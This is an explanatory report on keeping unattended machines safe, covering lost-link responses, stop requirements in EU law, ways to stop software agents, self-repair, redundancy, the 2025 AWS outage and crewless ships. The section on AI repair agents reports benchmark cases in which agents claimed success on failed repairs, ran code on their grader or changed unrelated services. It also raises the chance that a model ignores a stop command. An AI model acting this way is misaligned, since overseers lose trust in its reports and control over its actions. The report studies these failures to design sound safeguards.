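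The battery limits how long the drone can wait. If it is 6 kilometres from base and covers 10 metres per second against the wind, the return takes ten minutes. With 15 minutes of charge and a three-minute reserve for landing, it can circle for only two minutes.

A lost-link procedure can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its return procedure, and it flew about 37 kilometres, entering restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control. Like any other protective function, a lost-link procedure needs proof tests, in which someone deliberately cuts the link.

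### Needless stops and uncontrolled running

The designer has to decide how long communication can be lost before the machine acts. A short limit causes needless stops, while a long one lets the machine keep running with nobody in control.

Suppose the quarry truck has six link outages an hour, with an average length of one second. If the lengths follow an exponential distribution, the number of outages per hour that last longer than *T* seconds is

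6 × e^(−*T*).

The table applies this to the truck at 10 m/s. In the first three rows, the truck brakes at 2.5 m/s² once the limit has passed. In the last row, it starts to slow at 1.25 m/s² after half a second and speeds up again if the link returns.

| Response to silence | Distance from loss of link to standstill | Complete stops |
|---|---|---|
| Brake after 0.5 seconds | 25 m | One every 16 minutes |
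| Brake after 2 seconds | 40 m | One every 74 minutes |
| Brake after 5 seconds | 70 m | One every 25 hours |
| Slow gently after 0.5 seconds | 45 m | One every 34 days |

Slowing gently is better than waiting five seconds on both counts, because most outages end before the truck has stopped, though the truck loses some speed three or four times an hour. Real links also have longer outages than this distribution predicts, for instance when a truck drives behind a hill, so complete stops would be more common than once every 34 days. Measurements at the site would give a better estimate than any formula.

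The distance matters most if a remote operator is steering, because nobody then controls the truck until it stops. A truck that steers itself and detects obstacles can safely go further, perhaps to a lay-by. Its designers might let it finish the trip if they can show that its safety does not depend on supervision. They should also consider that one network failure can cut off a whole fleet. If the vehicles all stop at once, a quarry with fifty trucks loses money, but hundreds of cars in a city could block ambulances.

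### What the law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines such as warehouse robots and driverless quarry trucks, while road vehicles, ships and aircraft mostly fall under other laws. In general, an emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and must work in every operating mode. A machine does not need an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. The regulation allows emergency stops only as a backup to other safeguards.

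These stop rules do not apply to a machine's travelling function, which has its own. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately in four cases:

- the driver loses control,
- the machine receives a stop signal,
- it detects a fault in a safety-related part,
- it detects no validation signal within a specified time.

In the last case, the reversed logic is compulsory, but how long communication can be lost before the machine must stop is left open. A manufacturer could probably use the specified time to slow the machine gently, as long as it stops when that time is up.

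The regulation provides for a human supervisor for autonomous mobile machinery, who does not have to watch it constantly. Where this supervisory function is relevant, the machine must not be able to operate without it. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must still perform its safety functions by itself while carrying out these orders, so a remote start should not override its obstacle detector.

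One provision looks badly drafted. Under it, the supervisory function should allow the supervisor to start, move or stop the machine only when they can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. This condition is sensible for starting and moving, but read literally it would also disable the remote stop when a camera fails, which is when the supervisor may need it most. A safer design would treat loss of the picture as loss of supervision and stop the machine automatically.

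Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that, where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, so the provider must define it for each use. Requiring one is still useful, because stopping only the software may leave the equipment in a dangerous condition.

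The requirement is not yet in force because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the high-risk rules. According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that manage traffic infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) attributes the delay to the need to have standards and support measures in place first.

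According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the AI Act's technical requirements stopped applying directly to AI in machines on 27 July 2026. The European Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. Until then, a driverless quarry truck has to meet the machinery rules on stopping but not Article 14 of the AI Act. The delegated act is supposed to reflect the AI Act's requirements, so it will probably include some version of Article 14's stop button.

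At sea, IMO's voluntary code calls for an override, which means taking over control. This suits a ship better than a stop button, since a ship without propulsion may drift into danger. The override should be simple to operate, independent of the systems it controls, immediate in effect and available wherever someone can control the ship's navigation. An override from a shore centre depends on the communication link, so a ship that loses its connection has to rely on a fallback state.

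An immediate override also needs an operator who is ready to use it. Neves da Luz warns that link delays, a poor interface or fast automated actions can leave no meaningful opportunity to intervene. He recommends using the code's trial phase to test overrides under time pressure and with degraded connections, and to study failed interventions as well as successful voyages. This would be more informative than counting accident-free trips, because nobody may have tried the override on them. IMO's safety committee was due to start developing the framework for the trial phase in December 2026.

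### Stopping a software agent

A software agent carries out a task by choosing and issuing commands itself, often with the help of an AI model. Stopping an agent that runs equipment does not necessarily stop the equipment. Suppose an agent has opened a valve and started a pump that fills a tank at 20 litres per second. If someone stops the agent when the tank has room for another 6,000 litres, the pump keeps running and the tank overflows five minutes later.

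The reversed logic can prevent this. If the pump runs only while the agent renews its command every 30 seconds, it delivers at most 600 more litres after the agent stops. A cooling pump needs the opposite default because it should keep running when commands stop. Designers must therefore decide separately for each command what should happen if the agent stops communicating.

An operator may also want to remove the agent while the equipment keeps running. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) separates two roles that make this possible. A "control entity", which may be a human or software, operates the machine. A "command entity", which is always a human, authorises the control entity and can withdraw or transfer that authority. In the cooling pump example, the operator could transfer control from the agent to a simple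 controller without interrupting the flow.

Stopping an agent mid-task can leave the work half done, so tasks need points where they can be interrupted safely. Whether a task has such points often depends on the order of its steps. If an agent switches from cooling pump A to pump B by stopping A first, an interruption before B starts leaves the plant without cooling. If it starts B, checks the flow and only then stops A, an interruption between starting B and stopping A leaves both pumps running, which is wasteful but safe.

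Some steps, such as lifting a load with a crane, have no safe halfway point. The designer has to specify how to finish or undo such a step, preferably with a simple controller that works without the agent. If a lift takes 40 seconds, an ordinary stop may have to wait that long for the load to reach the ground. An emergency stop has to take effect immediately, so the crane needs brakes that hold the load in the air. The agent should also record each step before and after carrying it out, so that whoever restarts the work knows what is unfinished.

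Stopping an agent must also stop any commands waiting in a queue and any work the agent has passed to other agents. Similarly, the Machinery Regulation requires the stop controls of machines that work together to stop related equipment too if its continued operation could be dangerous.

An AI model may not obey a stop command, so the stop switch should not depend on the model. For the tank, a remote stop could signal a separate controller, which takes no commands from the agent, to open a relay in the pump's power supply. A float switch wired to the same relay would stop the pump when the tank is full, even if nobody has pressed the button.

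## Self-repair by restarting, reconfiguring and changing software

A fallback or a stop keeps a faulty machine out of danger but does not repair it. If nobody can come to fix it, the machine may still be able to restore the lost function by restarting a program, switching to a spare, or changing its software so that it no longer needs the broken part. Replacing the part takes a robot or a technician.

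### The repair loop

Suppose the navigation computer of a crewless ship suddenly gives a position 40 kilometres inland. A self-repair system might respond as follows:

1. Detect the fault. The position has moved further in one second than the ship can sail in an hour.
2. Locate it. The satellite receiver's raw data still look right, so the fault is probably in the program that combines them with other measurements.
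3. Choose a remedy, starting with the one that changes least. Here that means restarting the program.
4. Apply it while a second computer steers the ship.
5. Check the result. The new position has to agree with the radar's distance to the coast for ten minutes.
6. Undo the change if the check fails. Then try the next remedy, or stop trying and stay in the fallback.

Designers can easily neglect to undo a remedy that failed. If three failed remedies each leave a changed setting behind, the machine still has its original fault and now also has a combination of settings that nobody has tested.

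Siewiorek and Narasimhan, in *Fault-Tolerant Architectures for Space and Avionics Applications*, divide the response to a failure into eight stages. These include containing the fault before diagnosing it, and bringing the repaired unit up to date with the others before it rejoins them. They also describe two difficulties with rollback, the return to an earlier saved state. First, the saved state has to be older than the fault. If an error corrupts the ship's position at 10:00 and the system notices at 10:20, a copy from 10:15 already contains the error. Second, some actions, such as firing a rocket engine, are irreversible, so spacecraft avoid them while there is any doubt about the system's integrity.

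### Restarts

Restarting often works because many faults are transient. A program may have reached a state that its developers never tested, or radiation may have changed a bit in its memory, and loading a fresh copy removes the problem. A hot restart resumes everything from the point where the system detected the fault, which is possible only if nothing is damaged. In a warm restart, some processes survive. In a cold restart, the whole system reloads, which removes the most faults but takes the longest. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 1.2 kilometres during a 40-second restart, so another computer has to drive it in the meantime.

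A restart does not help if the cause of the crash persists, such as a faulty configuration file. The program will crash again and may keep doing so, so designers limit the number of restarts and lengthen the wait between them. The machine should also save its logs before restarting, because a restart can erase evidence of the cause.

A restart can also clear an alert without fixing the defect behind it, so a cleared alert is weak evidence of a repair. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test of AI agents that repair cloud services, reports that simply restarting components in a loop could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in an earlier test, even though the defect remained.

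### Spares and coverage

If the hardware has failed permanently, the machine needs a spare. The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, each carried two kinds of spare computer. The spare attitude-control computer stayed unpowered, while the spare command computer ran all the time and monitored the active one. A running spare can take over faster, but it uses power and ages.

Either way, the machine must detect the failure, identify the right unit and complete the switch. Coverage is the probability that it does all this correctly after a fault. Arnold (1973) showed in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model* that even a few single faults that bring down a duplicated system can severely reduce its reliability.

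Suppose two units run in parallel, one is enough, and each fails during a mission with probability *q*. If coverage is *c*, the system can fail in two ways. Either one unit fails and the machine mishandles the failure, or both units fail:

*P*(system fails) ≈ 2*q*(1 − *c*) + *q*².

With *q* = 0.1, the first term is 0.002 if *c* is 0.99 and 0.02 if *c* is 0.9. The second term is 0.01 in both cases, so when *c* is 0.9, mishandled single failures cause twice as many losses as double failures. Coverage matters even more when the hardware is more reliable. With *q* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.99, mishandled single failures are twenty times as likely as double failures.

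The exact formula for *n* units follows from the conditions for survival. Every failure must be covered, which has the probability (1 − *q*(1 − *c*))ⁿ, but this includes the case in which all the units fail and the machine handles each failure correctly. The system therefore fails with probability

1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *c*))ⁿ + (*qc*)ⁿ.

The table gives the results for *q* = 0.1.

| Units | Perfect coverage | *c* = 0.99 | *c* = 0.9 |
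|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.40% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.41% | 3.9% |

With 90 per cent coverage, adding a third unit makes the system less reliable, because the system may mishandle that unit's failure. With 99 per cent coverage, reliability starts to fall with the fourth unit. If coverage is below one half, two units are less reliable than one. *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* describes the same kind of optimum in the number of units for redundant systems in general.

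Coverage also tends to fall as units fail. Wu's *Reliability of Fault Tolerant Control Systems* used test data from an aircraft's flight controls. Coverage was 0.992 with four working units, which could outvote a faulty one, and 0.99 with three. It fell to 0.89 with two units, which could only compare their results, and to 0.75 with a single unit monitoring itself.

Wu shows that if the units are reliable and the mission is short, the chance of failure is roughly *n*λ*T*(1 − *c*), where λ is each unit's failure rate, *T* is the length of the mission and *c* is the coverage. For a one-hour flight with four units that each fail once in 10,000 hours, this gives 3.2 in a million. With three units it gives 3.0 in a million, which agrees with Wu's finding that removing the fourth unit slightly improved reliability. The chance that four independent units all fail in the same hour is only about 1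 in 10¹⁶. Wu warns that coverage is hard to estimate and depends on the situation, so the third decimal place of *c* deserves little trust. The calculation still gives designers good reason to improve switching before they add hardware.

### Memory errors and damaged chips

Radiation and ageing can change single bits in a computer's memory. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word, a small group of bits that the machine reads together. In a common scheme, the check bits let the machine correct one changed bit per word but only detect two. The machine therefore has to correct the first error before a second occurs in the same word. It does this by scrubbing, which means regularly reading the whole memory and writing back corrected values.

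Suppose a memory of a billion words suffers 100 random bit changes a day. Each word then has a daily error rate of *r* = 10⁻⁷, and the number of words with two errors after *t* days is about

10⁹ × (*rt*)² / 2.

Over ten years, the expected number of uncorrectable words is about 67 without scrubbing and about 0.02 with daily scrubbing. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but one particle can change several neighbouring bits. Designers therefore often spread the bits of each word across the chip.

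McWilliam, Khan and colleagues point out in *Zero-Maintenance of Electronic Systems* that faults can lie dormant for a long time before they cause an error. Scrubbing finds some of these faults because it also reads parts of the memory that the program seldom uses. The machine should also count the corrections, because a rising count in one area may mean that a chip there is failing. The machine can then move the data stored there before it loses any.

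A system with permanent damage must avoid using the damaged part. Spacecraft can reload their programs to avoid faulty memory. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits can be repaired in a similar way. Configuration data determine how their logic blocks connect, so a new configuration can leave out a broken block if enough blocks are free. McWilliam and colleagues, in a review revised in 2017, still considered this very difficult to do while the chip is running.

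### Robots that relearn how to move

A broken leg changes how the whole robot moves, so software cannot bypass it like a faulty memory chip. An influential experiment at Cornell University in 2006 used a four-legged robot that started without information about how its body parts were arranged. It had eight motorised joints with angle sensors, plus two tilt sensors. The robot made a random movement and generated 15 models of its body that might explain the measurements. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, performed it and revised the models. After 16 such movements, it used the best model to work out a way of walking.

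In 30 runs, the robot found the correct arrangement of its limbs 13 times, compared with 7 and 8 times for two versions that chose movements at random. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot estimated the remaining length with an average error of 2.2 centimetres, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 centimetres for the random versions. Searching only for changes in limb size made this diagnosis easier. The robot then found a new gait and could move forward again. It was the first physical robot to recover its own layout in this way, but most of its self-models were wrong, and the researchers used the best of the 30 for walking.

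Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, left out the diagnosis. Before deployment, a computer simulated millions of gaits for an undamaged six-legged robot and stored about 13,000 good ones in a map, arranged by how long each leg touched the ground. When the robot slowed down, it selected a promising gait, tried it and measured its speed with a camera. It then revised the predictions for that gait and similar ones. A common rule for this kind of search is to choose the gait *x* with the largest value of

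μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*),

where μ is the predicted speed, σ the uncertainty of the prediction and κ the weight given to exploring uncertain gaits. The search ended when a measured speed exceeded 90 per cent of the best remaining prediction.

The robot was tested with one leg shortened, unpowered or missing, and with two legs missing. Its standard gait reached 0.24 metres per second when it was intact, but only 0.03 to 0.05 when it was damaged. The new gaits reached median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second. Recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials, but one run in twenty took more than 134 seconds, slightly longer than the "less than two minutes" in the paper's summary. The method also worked on a robotic arm with 14 kinds of damage.

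Eight trials are harmless for a small robot on a laboratory floor, but a drone might crash on the first. In many such experiments, someone also returns the robot to its starting point between trials. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) describes a method that doesn't need these resets. Damaged robots using it recovered most of their ability to move while continuing their task among obstacles.

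Recent walking robots can respond without a separate search. Engineers train a controller in simulation with many different faults to infer a fault from the latest joint measurements and adjust the gait at once. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) tests this on a 68-kilogram four-legged robot that suddenly loses power in a joint. The real robot walked only on flat ground, and the tests on uneven ground were simulated. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) includes the failure of both hind legs, after which the robot drags its body.

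These controllers are fast, but they work best on faults that resemble those they were trained on. *FT-WBC* (2026) describes recent attempts to handle unfamiliar faults and extends the approach to robots with an arm, which have to stay balanced while reaching. Trial and error may still be useful for damage that nobody simulated. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) studies a simulated six-legged robot that loses a leg while walking and has to continue from whatever position it is in, with the detached leg left on the ground as an obstacle. The study scores each stretch of walking by multiplying the scores for speed, straightness, energy use and stability and taking the fourth root. A robot that scores 1 on three of these and 0.1 on the fourth gets only 0.56, so a fast gait that veers off course does not score well.

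### AI agents that repair software

Writing new code can address a wider range of faults than the other remedies, because it can handle faults for which nobody prepared a spare or a setting. Spacecraft teams have long written software corrections on Earth and sent them up by radio. AI agents can now attempt this work, along with simpler repairs such as changing a setting or returning to an earlier version. Most of the evidence on these agents comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately introduce faults into test copies of cloud services.

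Clark and colleagues tested three agents, using models from early 2026, on 90 faults. The agents repaired between 40 and 79 per cent of the faults, depending on the agent, the model and whether there were unrelated disturbances. Stratus had the highest rate, which Clark and colleagues attribute to its mechanism for undoing a failed repair and trying again. The highest rate for both diagnosing and repairing a fault correctly was 61 per cent. Agents often repaired a service despite a wrong diagnosis, either because a familiar remedy happened to work or because they detected that the fault persisted and tried something else.

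The agents did worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, diagnosed and repaired 61 per cent of the problems taken from older tests but 28 per cent of the new kinds, which included hardware faults and several faults at once. When a disk returned occasional errors, Claude Code and Stratus both blamed the application and never suggested examining the disk, in three runs each. This is a serious weakness for unattended machines, because their hardware will age.

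*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a stricter test. The test kept traffic running for three minutes after each repair and checked whether the fix survived a restart or a repeat of the event that had triggered the fault. Agents also failed if they changed anything outside their permitted scope. The best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3 per cent of the time. Both the tasks and the checks were different, so the lower figure does not mean that newer models are worse.

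In 1,638 of about 3,000 runs, the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59 per cent of these runs passed. In about half of the failures, the agent declared success while the service was still unhealthy, for example because damaged records remained. Nearly all the other failed runs failed a safety check, and in some of these the agent had spoiled its own repair with a further change. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose only from 39 per cent at the lowest setting to 44 per cent at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

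Human experts may still be far more reliable at some of this work. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of the faults, while the best automated system did so for 17.9 per cent.

Agents do especially badly when faults overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at a time. The test removed each fault after 4 to 12 minutes. None of the ten methods repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults in time, and a fixed set of rules with no AI model matched the best AI agents on repairs. Some agents left users worse off than if nobody had intervened. The researchers deliberately made the load unrealistic and used cheap models, so stronger models would probably do better. But a storm or a power cut can also cause many faults at once, and an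 unattended machine may then have only minutes to respond.

In one run, the right remedy was to replace a faulty software version with the previous one. Claude Code first tried two configuration changes that did not help and a patch that the test's safety rules rejected. It reached the right remedy only two minutes before the fault ended, too late for the repair to take effect. A rule to try restoring the previous version first whenever a fault follows a recent update would have been faster.

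An agent should not be the only way to switch to a spare. If it succeeded 64.3 per cent of the time, the coverage formula implies that a pair of units with *q* = 0.1 would fail about 7.4 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 10 per cent for one unit. An agent might do better at switching to a spare, which is easier than most of these repairs, but simple, tested logic can do it. An agent is more useful for the faults that this logic cannot handle, while the machine waits in its safe state. If the agent writes new code, someone also has to establish whether the repaired machine is still the one that the regulator approved.

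### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Automatic repair can also cause failures. Many services at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, depend on its database service, DynamoDB. Programs look up DynamoDB's network addresses by name in the domain name system (DNS), and automation keeps these addresses up to date as equipment fails or Amazon adds capacity. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program creates plans that list the current addresses. Three independent copies of a second program, the "enactor", apply the plans, so that the work continues if one copy fails.

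Late on 19 October 2025, two of these copies interfered with each other in the company's Northern Virginia region:

1. The first enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. It then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the second enactor put a much newer plan into effect.
3. The first enactor finally applied its old plan to the service's main address, overwriting the newer one. Its check was out of date by then.
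4. The second enactor ran a routine clean-up that deleted old plans, including the one that had just come into force. This removed every network address for the service.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all three enactors from applying a new plan. One slow enactor had disabled all three, which counts as a mishandled single fault in terms of coverage. Engineers identified the problem after 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by hand after 2 hours 37 minutes.

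By then other systems were failing too, including a program that manages Amazon's physical servers. It had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all at once. There were so many attempts that they expired before finishing, and the program queued them again. For example, if the program could complete 20 attempts a second and divided its time equally among 10,000, they would all finish after 500 seconds. If attempts expired after 300 seconds, none would succeed. In batches of 5,000, each batch would finish in 250 seconds, before the attempts expired. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this, but they eventually cleared the queues by limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the managing computers.

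Later, an automatic health check put new servers into use before their network settings had arrived. The check failed on healthy equipment, so the automation removed working capacity, returned it when the next check succeeded, and then removed it again. Engineers stopped this by switching off the automatic removal.

The whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that it took the messaging service Signal offline for hours. Amazon disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it had fixed the fault. The outage is weak evidence against automatic maintenance, because the automation had presumably prevented many smaller failures, though Amazon's account gives no figure for these. But people had to intervene at each of these stages, and an unattended machine would have needed some other way to stop its own repairs.

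### Limits, checks and a way back

The first safeguard is to limit what a repair program can change. In SRE-Marathon, a separate layer of software checks the target of every change and limits how many the agent can make at a time. No agent attempted a forbidden operation such as deleting the whole test system. But when one agent ran on one of the models, about 35 per cent of its actions affected services unrelated to the fault it was trying to repair. Permissions therefore have to be specific. For example, a program that repairs a ship's navigation display does not need access to the fire-suppression system.

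Limiting how quickly a system can change itself protects against a faulty detector. If each of 100 servers has an independent 1 per cent chance of being unhealthy, the chance that ten or more are unhealthy at once is less than 1 in 10 million. When a health check reports ten, a common cause is therefore far more likely than coincidence, and that cause may be a fault in the check itself. Amazon is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove after failed health checks. If the reports are correct, however, the limit leaves some faulty servers in use. A machine that nobody can reach also needs a limit on repeated repairs, after which it stays in its safe state.

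A repair should be checked by something independent of whatever made the repair. In an early version of Incident-Arena, an agent ran its own code on the computer that graded its work. An agent that can alter the test can make a failed repair appear successful, even by accident. A check can also happen too early, as when Amazon's enactor checked its plan only once, at the start. It should have checked again when applying the plan, doing both in a single operation that no other program could interrupt.

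The machine needs a software version known to work that it can return to. Many devices have two storage areas for software. The device installs an update in the unused area and starts from it, but keeps the old version in the other. If the new software does not signal within a set time that it is working, a small separate program restarts the device from the old version. Clean-up programs must never delete the version in use or the one kept for recovery.

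Returning to an older software version does not repair the data that the faulty version has changed. In 507 of the failed Incident-Arena runs, duplicate or inconsistent records remained. The machine therefore has to save its data along with each software version. Because it may take days to notice a fault, it also has to keep copies old enough to predate the fault.

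## Physical maintenance without people

After software switches a machine to its spare pump, the broken pump still needs a new bearing. Designers can deal with such damage in three ways when nobody is aboard: install enough spare capacity for the machine to reach its next port or depot despite the failures, have robots do the repairs, or divide the machinery into modules that are quick to swap. Much of the evidence comes from ships, where records show what the crew maintain and how long it takes.

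### How much work the crew do

*Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance* (Eriksen, 2021) analysed 26,433 maintenance jobs on five gas tankers. On average, a ship needed 14,311 hours of maintenance a year, the work of 8.3 full-time people.

Removing the crew hardly reduces the maintenance work. A ship with nobody aboard at sea needs no cabins or lifeboats, which saves 18 per cent of the work. But Eriksen assumed that it would need a second main engine, steering gear and rudder, which adds 14 per cent and leaves a net saving of 4 per cent. If the ship keeps small living quarters for a repair team, the total rises by 4 per cent instead. The 14 per cent is a rough figure. It assumes that two engines need twice as much maintenance as one, which may be too high, but it leaves out other duplicated equipment.

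The tankers spent only 14 per cent of their time in port. Doing all the physical maintenance there would take 10.8 people working day and night at every call. Eriksen considers this feasible but calls it a theoretical minimum, because jobs overrun, remote terminals have few mechanics, and oil and gas terminals restrict work during loading. Maintenance is easier on small ships. It took 7 per cent of the crew's working time on a small ferry, compared with about half on three larger ships, excluding catering from the latter.

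Most planned maintenance on a ship can wait until it reaches port. In a case study of an engine's cooling system, the nine regular jobs took about 2.5 hours per ship per month, and only one was due more often than monthly. Unplanned repairs are the harder problem. Eriksen and two colleagues rated the risk of ten ways the engine's lubricating oil cooler can fail, based on the probability and consequences of each. With a crew to make repairs, none was high risk. Without a crew, six were high risk on short voyages and eight on fourteen-day voyages, which give a slow leak time to drain the system.

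Adding a second cooler reduced all but one of these risks. The exception was a leak inside the cooler that lets water into the oil, because the contaminated oil continues to damage the engine's bearings even after the ship switches to the second cooler. The study's solution was a double-walled cooler, in which either liquid would leak into the gap between the walls instead of mixing with the other.

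Crews also notice trouble before it becomes a failure. From 7,205 reports of near-misses on ships, Eriksen selected 481 that could have led to a fire, flooding or a collision. People on board had discovered 87 per cent of them, and alarms and instruments the rest. Human error had also caused between 29 and 45 per cent of the incidents, depending on the type. The ships were built for a crew and carried fewer sensors than an uncrewed ship would. But more sensors would not put out fires or stop leaks, and Eriksen judged that nearly all the fire and flooding incidents would have been harder to control with nobody aboard.

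### Spare pumps and common causes

Eriksen and Lützen calculated the risk of losing a pumping function that the engine depends on, to find out how far spare capacity can replace repair. Their failure rate comes from OREDA, a database of equipment on offshore oil and gas installations, which records 524 critical pump failures in 8.67 million operating hours, or one in about 16,500 hours. The ship in their calculation spends half the year at sea, and mechanics can reach it only in port.

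With two pumps, one running and one on standby, the chance of losing both on a voyage of length *t* is about (λ*t*)²/2, where λ is the failure rate. In a total time *T* at sea the ship makes *T*/*t* voyages, so the chance of losing the function at some point is about

(*T*/*t*) × (λ*t*)²/2 = λ²*Tt*/2.

A failed pump stays broken for longer on a longer voyage, so the risk is proportional to the length of each voyage, even when the pumps run for the same total number of hours. A ship that sails for fourteen days at a time has fourteen times the risk of one that returns to port daily.

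For these results, Eriksen and Lützen assumed that the pumps fail independently. They then repeated the calculation assuming that 1 per cent of failures disable all the pumps at once. The table gives the chance of losing the function in a year.

| Arrangement | Independent failures only | 1% of failures disable all pumps |
|---|---|---|
| One pump | 23% | 23% |
| Two pumps, one-day voyages | 0.02% | 0.28% |
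| Two pumps, fourteen-day voyages | 0.26% | 0.53% |
| Three pumps, fourteen-day voyages | 0.0018% | 0.26% |

On fourteen-day voyages, a third pump makes the function more than a hundred times as reliable if failures are independent, but only twice as reliable if 1 per cent of them are not independent. In that case, a fourth pump would make almost no difference.

A standard formula shows why. Let *q* be the probability that one unit fails during the mission, and β the share of its failures that come from a common cause and disable every unit. If one of *n* units is enough, the system fails with a probability of about

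β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ.

The second term is the chance that all the units fail separately, and it shrinks rapidly as *n* grows. The first term does not contain *n*, so extra units cannot reduce it. The table uses *q* = 0.1.

| Units | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

With β = 0.05, the probability levels off near 0.005. Adding a fourth unit to three barely lowers it, whereas keeping three units and cutting β to 0.01 reduces it by two thirds. Designers can lower β by putting the units in separate rooms, giving them separate fuel and cooling supplies, or buying them from different manufacturers. This limit is separate from the coverage problem, in which the machine has a working spare but fails to switch to it.

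The weak point is the value of β, on which Eriksen and Lützen found no data. They chose 1 per cent to show that even a small share matters. They also cite another researcher's estimate of up to 10 per cent but could not tell where it came from. Common-cause failures are rare and depend on the particular installation, so laboratory tests seldom reveal them. In 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* lost power in a storm off Norway and nearly ran aground when its three running diesel generators all lost oil pressure. Bad weather and poor operating practice had together disabled generators that appeared independent. The crew restarted enough of them to get away from the coast.

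In the MASS Code, IMO states that redundant subsystems should keep working even after systematic failures, which result from faulty work processes. Identical spares are not enough, because if a supplier has machined every pump's bearing wrongly, a third pump of the same make will not help. Under the code, the risk assessment should also consider foreseeable events that could affect several systems at once.

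Replacing parts before they fail also reduces *q*, but a part's age is a poor predictor of failure. Eriksen cites a NASA estimate that 77 to 92 per cent of failures occur at random over a component's life. Monitoring can catch some of these, but only if they produce a measurable symptom early enough. If a pump bearing begins to vibrate 100 hours before it fails, a ship on a three-day voyage has time to reach a mechanic. On a fourteen-day voyage, the warning may only allow the ship to start the standby pump before the bearing fails.

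### The crewless ship *Defiant*

The US military's research agency, DARPA, is testing the spare-capacity strategy on *Defiant*, a ship with no provision for people. It is 180 feet (55 metres) long and weighs 240 tonnes without its load. DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022) calls the principle "graceful degradation". Individual machines may fail and stay broken, as long as the ship can still make at least 15 knots after a year at sea. To achieve this, the design spreads power generation over several places and combines it with large batteries and propulsion pods.

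The speed target leaves room for many failures, because the power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. *Defiant* has reached nearly 20 knots. At 15 knots it needs only about (15/20)³, or 42 per cent, of the power it needs at 20. If four equal units supplied that power, any two would be enough. Even if each unit had a 30 per cent chance of failing during the year, at least two would survive with a probability of

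1 − (0.3⁴ + 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³) ≈ 92 per cent,

provided that they failed independently. The chance that all four survived would be only 24 per cent. The number of units and their failure rate are invented, but they show how a fairly reliable ship can consist of unreliable machines.

The programme also has a reliability target. In Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant*, a manager at Serco, which designed the ship, lists "90% reliability at sea for a year" among the ship's key features. The article does not define "reliability". If it means a 90 per cent chance of completing a year without outside help, about five ships in a fleet of fifty would still need help each year.

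At Eriksen and Lützen's failure rate, the chance that all the pumps for one function fail independently during a year at sea is about 10 per cent with two pumps, 1.7 per cent with three and 0.2 per cent with four. If 1 per cent of failures have a common cause, that adds about 0.5 percentage points. A ship that depends on ten such functions would then have about an 80 per cent chance of getting through the year with three pumps for each function, and 93 per cent with four. Adding more pumps could not raise this above 95 per cent. If common causes made up 10 per cent of failures, the maximum would be 59 per cent. *Defiant* may use more reliable equipment, but its designers face the same limit unless they keep common causes very rare.

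The demonstrations so far have been much shorter than a year. According to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log of the trials, *Defiant* left Port Angeles in Washington State in early September 2025 and covered more than 1,100 nautical miles to Port Hueneme in California in five days, averaging about 9 knots. It entered and left harbour and docked several times using its autonomy system, then covered another 1,000 nautical miles and arrived in Long Beach at the end of the month.

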